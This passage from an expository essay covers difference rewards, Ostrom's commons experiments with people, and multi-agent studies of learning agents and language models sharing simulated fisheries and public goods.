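The average default did well in every version of the problem and was the least sensitive to how randomly the agents chose. Attending every night was a poor default when agents went out only once or twice, but it matched the average default when they went out six times, since the two are then almost the same. The default of staying at home did slightly worse as the number of nights rose. The team game did poorly throughout, although it is factored. To calculate its reward with the average default, however, an agent has to know the attendance on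 all seven nights.

### The routing simulations

In work published in 2002, Wolpert and Tumer also applied wonderful life utility to simulated data networks of 5 to 18 routers. They compared routers using it with selfish routers that sent each packet along the shortest path, given the exact current load on every router. The routers using wonderful life utility had to learn from past results. For each possible decision, they looked up the most similar past situation and assumed the result would be the same. To calculate the second term of the utility, Wolpert and Tumer erased all traffic with the same destination as the router's packets, which they admitted was a crude estimate of the effect set.

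They chose networks in which extra links cause Braess' paradox for selfish routers. These are some of the average costs per packet, without and with the extra links:

| Network and load | Selfish, without | Selfish, with | Wonderful life, without | Wonderful life, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| six-traveller layout, load 3 | 66.5 | 73.0 | 66.7 | 64.5 |
| larger network, load 2 from each source | 143.6 | 124.4 | 143.7 | 126.9 |
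| larger network, load 4 from each source | 165.4 | 197.7 | 166.0 | 165.6 |
| larger network, load 6 from each source | 186.7 | 205.1 | 187.4 | 191.6 |

The learning routers usually made good use of the new links or ignored them. At the heaviest load in the larger network, the links worsened their performance too, though less than that of the selfish routers. At light loads the selfish routers sometimes did slightly better, because they had no estimation errors. Wolpert and Tumer state that selfish routing led to costs up to 32 per cent higher than their method, but their figures for one small network with light traffic are 8.35 and 5.93, a difference of 41 per cent.

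These results depended on a second algorithm, which had access to the loads on all the routers. Wolpert and Tumer let it make some of the decisions because the simple learner never experimented. A "steering" parameter set how often it did so, from 0 for never to 1 for always, and was 0.5 for all the costs in the table. Without steering, the learner did about as well as selfish routing in the six-traveller layout and worse in the larger network. With a little steering, it did better than selfish routing.

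The experiments therefore give stronger support to the choice of private utility than to the claim that routers with poor information can learn to use it. The learner without help had an aligned goal and still did worse than a selfish algorithm with perfect information. Wolpert and Tumer didn't test a selfish learner with the same crude program, which would have been an interesting comparison.

### Difference rewards in later systems

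Similar ideas have reappeared in larger learning systems. In *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, Foerster and colleagues (2018) trained a central program to predict the team's reward from everyone's actions. They scored each agent by how much better its action was than the average of its own alternatives, with the other agents' actions fixed. This score is close to the aristocrat utility. They avoided that utility's circularity because their learning rule adjusts the agent's probabilities directly, and subtracting the average only reduces the noise in the adjustment without changing its expected direction.

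In *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Liu, Liang and colleagues used a team game to train language models to write and program together, giving all of them the same reward for their joint answer. They compared each joint answer with others that the models gave to the same prompt, which removes the noise from differences in prompt difficulty. The comparison doesn't separate one model's contribution from another's, so a model can receive credit for its partner's good work. This may matter little with two or three models, but the earlier experiments suggest that it would matter more in a large team.

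Computing a difference reward for such a team would require working out what the result would have been without one model's message. This is harder than in the bar problem, because later messages respond to earlier ones. If the designer blanks one message and keeps the rest, the remaining messages may refer to a suggestion that nobody made. If he reruns the whole conversation, he needs another run for every agent he scores, and chance differences between the runs add noise.

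In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues tested how well automatic methods can find the agent and step responsible for a failure. They collected failures from 127 systems of language-model agents and had people mark the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, so a reward based on such judgments would often have gone to the wrong agent. These figures are for the models of early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

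### Wrong counterfactuals and agents that keep their own goals

A wrong estimate of an agent's effects can do as much damage as selfishness. Wolpert and Tumer showed this with groups of one leader and two followers, in which the followers always went to the bar on the same night as their leader. In a simplified case there are two nights, 0 and 1. The group adds 1 to G if all three go on night 1 and nothing if they all go on night 0. Suppose G also assigns 3 to a leader on night 0 with both followers on night 1, although this can never happen.

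If the designer knows that the followers copy the leader, he resets all three to night 0 in the second term. The leader gets 1 − 0 = 1 for night 1 and 0 for night 0, so it correctly chooses night 1. If he resets only the leader, it gets 1 − 3 = −2 for night 1 and still 0 for night 0. The leader then learns to choose night 0, which makes G lower by 1 in every round.

In the full experiment, Wolpert and Tumer built a reward table for which leaders with wrong effect sets would drive world utility G to its minimum. When the guesses about who affected whom were random, performance started badly and got worse. After 500 weeks they let a program correct the guesses by finding the two agents whose choices most closely matched each agent's own, and G jumped to its maximum almost at once. With randomly generated reward tables, the correction came after 2,000 weeks and briefly made performance worse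 before the agents reached the optimum. The method suited this experiment because the followers did copy their leaders, but matching choices are not always evidence of influence, since two agents may be responding to the same event.

All these remedies also require a G that the designer can write down and calculate. Wonderful life utility aligns agents with G as written, even if it omits something important. If G for a fishery counts only this year's catch, boats that pursue it will coordinate well, but they will take fish that would have bred next year.

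When agents keep their own goals, a toll's effectiveness depends on how well the manager can observe what they do. Suppose each of the ten pasture users hides half of her animals from the manager, who charges the usual 0.45 per unit on the rest. The effective toll is then 0.225, total use settles at about 0.70 instead of 0.5, and G is 0.208. This is 83 per cent of the best total, compared with 33 per cent with no toll.

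## Commons experiments with people, learning agents and language models

In the models of overuse, each agent has a known private utility and always finds the action that serves it best. An experimenter can't guarantee either condition. She can set how much money each outcome pays, but a player may also care about fairness, dislike breaking promises or misjudge what the others will do. An experiment on a shared resource therefore tests both whether players want only their own earnings and whether they are good at getting them. If the result differs from the prediction for selfish players, further experiments are needed to find out which assumption failed.

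### Eight players and two markets

Elinor Ostrom ran the best-known series of commons experiments with people at Indiana University with Roy Gardner and James Walker. *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (Ostrom, 1999) describes the basic version, in which eight people at computer terminals divide their tokens between two markets in each of 20 to 30 rounds. A token in the first market always earns 5 cents. The second market is the shared resource. If the players put a total of X tokens into it, it pays out 23X − 0.25X² cents, which they divide in proportion to the tokens each put in. (The printed formula has 25 instead of 0.25, but only 0.25 fits the other figures.) The instructions mention only markets, not fish or timber.

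A token in the resource could have earned 5 cents elsewhere, so player i's gain from using it, her rent, is

x_i × (18 − 0.25X) cents.

This is the earlier model of overuse in different units, with total rent as the world utility G. Total rent reaches its maximum of 324 cents at X = 36. Greedy players put in 8 tokens each, which makes X = 64 and reduces the rent to 128 cents, or 39.5 per cent of the maximum.

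The prediction is the same whether players receive 10 tokens a round or 25, because a greedy player wants to use only 8. But in the experiments, groups with 10 tokens each earned on average 37 per cent of the maximum rent, close to the prediction, while groups with 25 tokens each earned −3 per cent, slightly worse than if they had left the resource alone. Ostrom (2002), in *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*, gives averages of 34 and 21 per cent. In both accounts the 25-token groups did worse than greedy agents would have. They were still far from the minimum, since putting in all 200 tokens would have cost them 6,400 cents.

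The close match for the poorer groups is also less impressive than it looks, because individual players rarely chose the predicted 8 tokens. They tended to put in more and more until returns fell sharply, cut back, and started again once returns recovered. These swings lower the average rent even when average use matches the prediction. If total use alternates between 44 and 84 tokens, it averages the predicted 64, but the rent alternates between 308 and −252 cents and averages only 28. Groups whose players have 10 tokens each can't swing as far, because their total can't exceed 80.

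A simulation supports this explanation. Ostrom reports that Peter Deadman programmed artificial agents with simple rules of thumb like those the players seemed to use. The agents' returns rose and fell as the players' had, and ended up near the greedy prediction with 10 tokens and near zero with 25. The two groups could therefore get different returns even if they were equally selfish.

People can also fail where selfishness would have served them well. In *Probabilistic Destruction of Common Pool Resources*, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave players a resource that their use might destroy for good. When equilibrium play carried a substantial risk of destruction, every group destroyed the resource, usually quickly. In another version, one equilibrium was completely safe and gave almost the best possible rent. The groups didn't settle there, even though no player could have gained by deviating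 from it.

Ostrom notes in her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems* (2010), that players in repeated public goods games start by contributing more than the equilibrium amount and slowly drift down towards it, whereas users of a common resource start with results below the equilibrium and drift up. This contrast may partly come from how the games are designed. Greedy players in a standard public goods game contribute nothing, which is the minimum possible, so any mistake by a confused player looks like generosity. In the two-market game, a confused player can use too much as easily as too little.

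### What talking changes

After ten silent rounds, the experimenters let the players talk face to face before each decision. The players then returned to their terminals to choose anonymously, and afterwards they learned the group's total use but not how much each player had used. Nobody enforced their agreements. Such talk doesn't help greedy players, because each would promise restraint and then use more.

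Ostrom's 2002 survey reports that groups with 10 tokens each raised their yield from 34 to 99 per cent of the maximum. Even when players first had to pay for the chance to talk, yields averaged about 80 per cent. The results for groups with 25 tokens each, including those that could fine one another, were as follows:

| Treatment (25 tokens each) | Share of maximum rent | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
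| no talk, no fines | 21% | 21% |
| fines, no talk | 37% | 9% |
| one discussion | 55% | 55% |
| a discussion before every round | 73% | 73% |
| one discussion, fines imposed by the experimenters | 85% | 67% |
| a discussion and fines adopted by vote | 93% | 90% |

Talking did not change the payoffs, so it must have changed what the players knew or what they wanted. Before they talked, the players may not have worked out that 36 tokens was best. Moir tested this in 1995 by telling players which joint plan would earn the group the most. Use changed in the next round and then returned to its old level, so knowing the best plan was not enough to sustain the change. Isaac, McCue and Plott had found the same in a public goods game.

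Talking also lets players learn what the others intend, but this shouldn't restrain a greedy player, because the more she trusts the others, the safer it is to cheat. Suppose the group agrees on 4.5 tokens each. A player with 25 tokens who trusts the others to keep the agreement earns the most by putting in about 20, which raises her rent from about 40 cents to 103.

Talking must therefore have worked at least partly by changing private utilities. Breaking a promise now had a downside that the payoff table didn't include. Ostrom describes players who became indignant when total use exceeded the agreed level and scolded the unknown offender, once as "some scumbucket". Offenders often went back to the agreed level. Another explanation is that players held back because they expected cheating to ruin cooperation in later rounds. Perfectly greedy players wouldn't reason like this in a game with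 a known maximum length. They would have no reason to hold back in the last round, so they would have none in the round before, and so on back to the first. Few people reason that far ahead, though, so real players might still have held back for this reason.

Players with 25 tokens broke their agreements 13 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for players with 10. Ostrom attributes this to a greater temptation, but a player who broke the agreement stood to gain slightly less cash with 25 tokens (about 31 cents) than with 10 (about 36 cents), because the experimenters paid out only half of the computer earnings in the 25-token version. A single player who cheats as profitably as she can does much more damage with 25 tokens, lowering total rent by 19 per cent, compared with 2 per cent with 10. Better equipment, such as chainsaws instead of handsaws for woodcutters, makes a shared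 resource more vulnerable to a single cheat even if cheating is no more profitable.

### What fines change

Fines change the game by giving each player a new action, and they change the payoff from overuse for anyone who expects to be fined. In these experiments, a player could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another player 10 to 80 cents. This option should make no difference if the players are greedy. Punishing a heavy user benefits everyone, but only the punisher pays the fee, so punishment is also a public good and greedy players are predicted to impose no fines.

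Players imposed many fines, especially when the fee for doing so was low. They mostly fined heavy users, although some took revenge on light users whom they suspected of having fined them. When players could not communicate, fining raised the yield from 21 to 37 per cent, but fees and fines used up 28 points of that, leaving players worse off than without fines. Groups that discussed and voted for their own system of fines lost only 3 points, because few players broke the agreement and so few fines were needed.

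The highest yields come from a small and possibly unusual sample. In Ostrom's 1999 review, six groups of experienced players could choose a joint plan and a level of fines. Four did so and earned 93 per cent of the maximum, with players breaking the agreement 4 per cent of the time. The two that didn't earned 56 per cent, and their players broke agreements 42 per cent of the time. But the groups themselves decided whether to adopt fines. Groups whose members already trusted one another may have found it easier to agree on rules and would perhaps have done well without them. Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (1992), conclude only that self-governance is possible, which four successful groups are enough to show.

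### Villages, irrigation systems and forests

Students playing for a few dollars might behave differently from people who live off a resource. Juan-Camilo Cardenas repeated the experiments in Colombian schoolhouses with more than 200 villagers who used local forests, and got results broadly similar to the students', both with and without communication. Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt found that fishers on a Brazilian lake who contributed more in a public goods game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape. The game therefore seems to measure something that affects how people fish, though we can't tell what from a correlation.

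Cardenas and two colleagues also compared talk with regulation. People in five villages could talk after the first ten rounds. In five others, the experimenters announced a limit on the time each person could spend in the forest, set at the best level for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection per round and a penalty for exceeding it. According to Ostrom, the villagers under the regulation used the forest more than those who could talk. She sees this as part of wider evidence that outside rules can crowd out voluntary restraint. Weak enforcement may also have contributed, because a selfish villager gains on average by breaking the limit unless the penalty is more than 16 times what he gets from the extra time. The comparison doesn't show that the weakly enforced rule was worse than no rule.

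Ostrom's main evidence from outside the laboratory on whether users can govern themselves comes from irrigation in Nepal. Wai Fung Lam compared 150 systems, some governed by the farmers who used them and others by government agencies. The farmers often built their dams from mud, stones and branches, while agencies used concrete and iron. After allowing for differences in terrain and size, Lam found that the farmers' systems were in better repair, delivered more water and produced more crops. A later analysis of 229 systems confirmed the result.

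The farmers meet regularly, appoint monitors and punish people who take water out of turn, as the most successful laboratory groups did. But nobody randomly assigned the systems to farmers or agencies. Agencies may have taken over places where cooperation was already difficult, and statistical controls correct only for the differences that Lam measured.

Evidence on forests has the same weakness. One study found no difference in density between 76 officially protected forests and 87 others. Another study, of 178 groups of forest users, found that forests were denser where users did more monitoring. Monitoring may protect trees, but people may also guard a forest more carefully when it still has valuable trees.

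After coding many cases, Ostrom stopped looking for particular rules that always work and instead described features that long-lived systems share. These include clear boundaries, a say for most users in changing the rules, monitors who answer to the users, and penalties that start low and rise with repeated offences. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás reviewed more than 100 studies of these features and found that in two-thirds of the studies, successful systems had most of them and failed ones did not.

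Government ownership can also remove restraints that already exist. Many developing countries nationalised land and water in the 1950s and 1960s. Ostrom describes how village rules lost their legal standing while governments lacked the money and staff to replace them, so forests that once had working rules became open access in practice.

Users who govern a commons themselves can adopt rules that lower their summed utility. In Ostrom's 2002 account, users weigh what they would gain from new rules against the burden of negotiating, adapting and monitoring. New rules pass when those who expect to gain have enough votes under the group's procedure. Suppose 60 herders would each gain 10 from a rule and the other 40 would each lose 20. A majority vote adopts the rule, and the summed utility falls by 200. If every herder has to consent, the proposal fails. As in the market where no trader accepts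 a loss, unanimous consent by well-informed users keeps the sum from falling, as long as the rule affects nobody outside the group. But a single objector can then block a rule that would help everyone else.

### Learning agents and shared rewards

When the agents are programs, the experimenter can write their private utilities, which rules out hidden motives such as pride in keeping promises. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat and colleagues (2017) trained agents that moved around a simulated map and received a reward for each apple they collected. Apples grew back faster where other apples remained nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovered. Agents could also fire a beam that briefly removed another agent from play. Each agent learned only from its own rewards.

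As the agents became better at finding apples, they picked the patches bare and their total reward fell. Later they learned to use the beam against one another. With some agents out of play at any moment, fewer were picking, so the apples lasted longer and the total recovered, although each agent still pursued only its own reward. Having fewer pickers might help because, in the simple model of overuse, ten greedy users together get a third of the best total and two get 89 per cent. On maps with areas that were easy to defend, some agents kept the others out and the rewards became very unequal.

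Designers can also make agents share their rewards. The two-market game shows how much sharing it takes. Suppose each of eight greedy agents gives a fraction s of its rent to the other seven in equal parts. Its private utility is then

(1 − s) × (its own rent) + (s/7) × (the total rent of the others).

Each agent now bears some of the harm it causes and settles at 18(1 − s)/(2.25 − 2s) tokens.

| Fraction given away | Tokens per agent | Share of maximum rent |
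|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 39.5% |
| 1/4 | 7.7 | 49% |
| 1/2 | 7.2 | 64% |
| 3/4 | 6.0 | 89% |
| 7/8 | 4.5 | 100% |

The private utilities add up to G in every row, but greedy agents maximise G only in the last row, where each agent's utility is G/8.

Sharing takes effect less gradually in the earlier public goods game, where contributing a token costs a player 0.6 and gives the other three a total of 1.2. If all four agents share a fraction s of their earnings in the same way, contributing a token changes an agent's private utility by s − 0.6. Agents therefore contribute nothing if they give away half of their earnings and everything if they give away 61 per cent. A designer who tries modest amounts of sharing and sees no improvement might wrongly conclude that sharing doesn't work. Sharing rewards also brings back the noise of the team game, which difference rewards reduce.

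### Language models in a simulated fishery

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how text continues. An experimenter can make it act as an agent by describing a situation and asking for its decision. Unlike the apple pickers, it has no reward function for the game, so its private utility is hard to identify.

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation for testing such agents. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they decide privately and simultaneously how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and can discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit, but the stock collapses if fewer than 5 tonnes are left. A run lasts at most 12 months. Two other versions use the same arithmetic for sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

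The five agents can catch 50 tonnes a month indefinitely, or 120 tonnes each over a full run. If they empty the lake in the first month, they average 20 each. Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in each of the three settings. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months survived | Average catch per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 | 66.0 |
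| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 | 62.4 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The best model achieved 55 per cent of the possible total, and most of the others destroyed the resource almost at once. With 15 runs per model, the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus is a single run. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models would behave.

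Letting the agents talk helped, as it did with people. Piatti and colleagues repeated the experiment without discussion for the four models that had survived in more than a tenth of their runs, and overuse rose by 22 per cent. Most of the talk was negotiation, and in most conversations the agents agreed on catches that the lake could sustain.

### Greed, poor forecasts or imitation

A model that empties the lake might be greedy, might fail to foresee the collapse, or might be continuing a familiar story about overfishing. The outcome alone doesn't show which, partly because greed does not always lead to overuse in this game. Suppose four partners will each take 10 tonnes every month, whatever happens. A selfish agent that knows when the game ends does best to also take 10 tonnes a month for the first eleven months, because any fish it leaves will double. In the last month it takes the remaining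 60, for a total of 170 tonnes. If it took 60 tonnes in the first month, the lake would be empty and its total would stay at 60.

The calculation changes if the other four are selfish too. In the last month they all take as much as they can. In the month before, a tonne left in the lake becomes two, but each agent can expect only a fifth of that, or 0.4 tonnes, so it takes the tonne now. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Agents can therefore empty the lake immediately either because they can't plan ahead or because they plan perfectly and expect the others to be selfish.

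Piatti and colleagues favour poor foresight as the explanation for the agents' overuse of the stock. One piece of their evidence comes from adding a sentence to the agents' memory that stated how much everyone could take before the stock would shrink. They call this "universalization", after the moral question of what would happen if everybody did the same. It raised average survival by 4 months and the average catch by 29 units. The sentence supplies a forecast without changing anybody's reward, so it should not have helped an agent that already understood the danger and didn't care. But the agents may also have taken it as a hint about how the experimenter wanted them to behave.

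Moir's players had a similar piece of information and soon ignored it, perhaps because the two games give selfish players different incentives. In the two-market game, a selfish player who knows the best plan still gains by departing from it in every round. In GovSim, a selfish agent that expects the others to show restraint has good reason to hold back until the end, so information can help by correcting a mistake.

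The researchers also tested the models' skills separately. Models that were better at calculating the sustainable catch sustained the lake for longer, and this skill accounted for 76 to 82 per cent of the variation in survival between models, depending on the version of the test. A test of how much a model would catch on its own accounted for 92 per cent, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the test measures nearly the same choice as the simulation. More advanced models also tend to be better at other things, including following conversational norms, so the correlations don't isolate the effect of forecasting.

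Agents' goals also affect the outcome. In another experiment, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53 to 33 per cent and the average catch from 66 to 35. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to catch less. The newcomer also hadn't seen the earlier months, so part of the damage may have come from not knowing the group's habits.

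In the standard version the goal is less clear, and a model can read the set-up in different ways, as researchers have. Piatti and colleagues wrote the instructions to avoid encouraging either greed or cooperation, but *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes the agents as having individual goals of maximising their consumption and survival.

*Theory of Scene* (2026) removes some of the ambiguity by instructing every agent to maximise its own long-run harvest. The agents see all past catches but can't talk, and they get no universalization sentence. If the model actually pursues the stated goal, heavy fishing in the early months suggests that it forecast the lake or the other agents badly. Because the agents already see what others caught, comparing them with agents that can also talk isolates the effect of talking.

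One way to detect imitation is to change the story while keeping the numbers the same. The models in GovSim did better with fish than with sheep or factories, although the arithmetic was the same. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishing story is easier because it involves one quantity, whereas the pasture has both grass and sheep. Models may also have read more about sustainable fishing. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly keeps the model and the fishery fixed and varies the relations between the agents. If such changes alter the catch, the agents are responding to something other than the payoffs.

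One could also keep the story but change the numbers. If the fish tripled each month instead of doubling, the five agents could safely take 66 tonnes between them. A model that worked this out would catch about 13 tonnes, while one repeating a familiar answer might still take 10.

### Free-riding and lawmaking by language models

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita et al., 2025) tested language models in public goods games where players could pay to punish one another. According to *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models built for extended reasoning more often avoided costly punishment and contributed less, which lowered both their own payoffs and the group's. If poor reasoning caused overuse, we would expect these models to cooperate more.

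The difference between the games may reconcile this with GovSim. In GovSim's lake, catching fewer fish can be in an agent's own long-run interest, so an agent that forecasts better has more reason to hold back. In a single round of a public goods game, contributing and punishing both leave an agent worse off, so a model that works this out more reliably will free-ride more. If this is right, more capable models should do better in commons where the problem is poor foresight, but worse where defecting is in each agent's own interest, unless something else restrains them.

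*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) examines whether agents can write their own rules, a question that Ostrom's voting groups raised. Five language-model agents share a fishery and can pass laws that punish large catches, move resources between agents or expel a member. When fish were abundant, the ability to pass laws raised the share of runs in which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. So without laws, at least 22.5 per cent of runs lost a member even though there was enough for everyone.

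When the fishery could not feed all five, the advantage disappeared. The agents drafted laws that would have saved the group, including some that would have expelled members, but then voted these laws down. More time to reason and initial reserves each helped somewhat.

Selfishness alone doesn't easily explain these votes. Suppose the lake can feed four agents and all five will starve if nobody leaves. A selfish agent should accept a law that expels one member by lot, since it would have a four in five chance of surviving instead of none. If the law names the member to expel, the other four have even more reason to vote for it. The agents may have failed to foresee the famine, or they may have been unwilling to sacrifice anyone, perhaps because their training discourages harm. An experimenter could separate these explanations by telling the agents, just before the vote, who will starve under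 each law.
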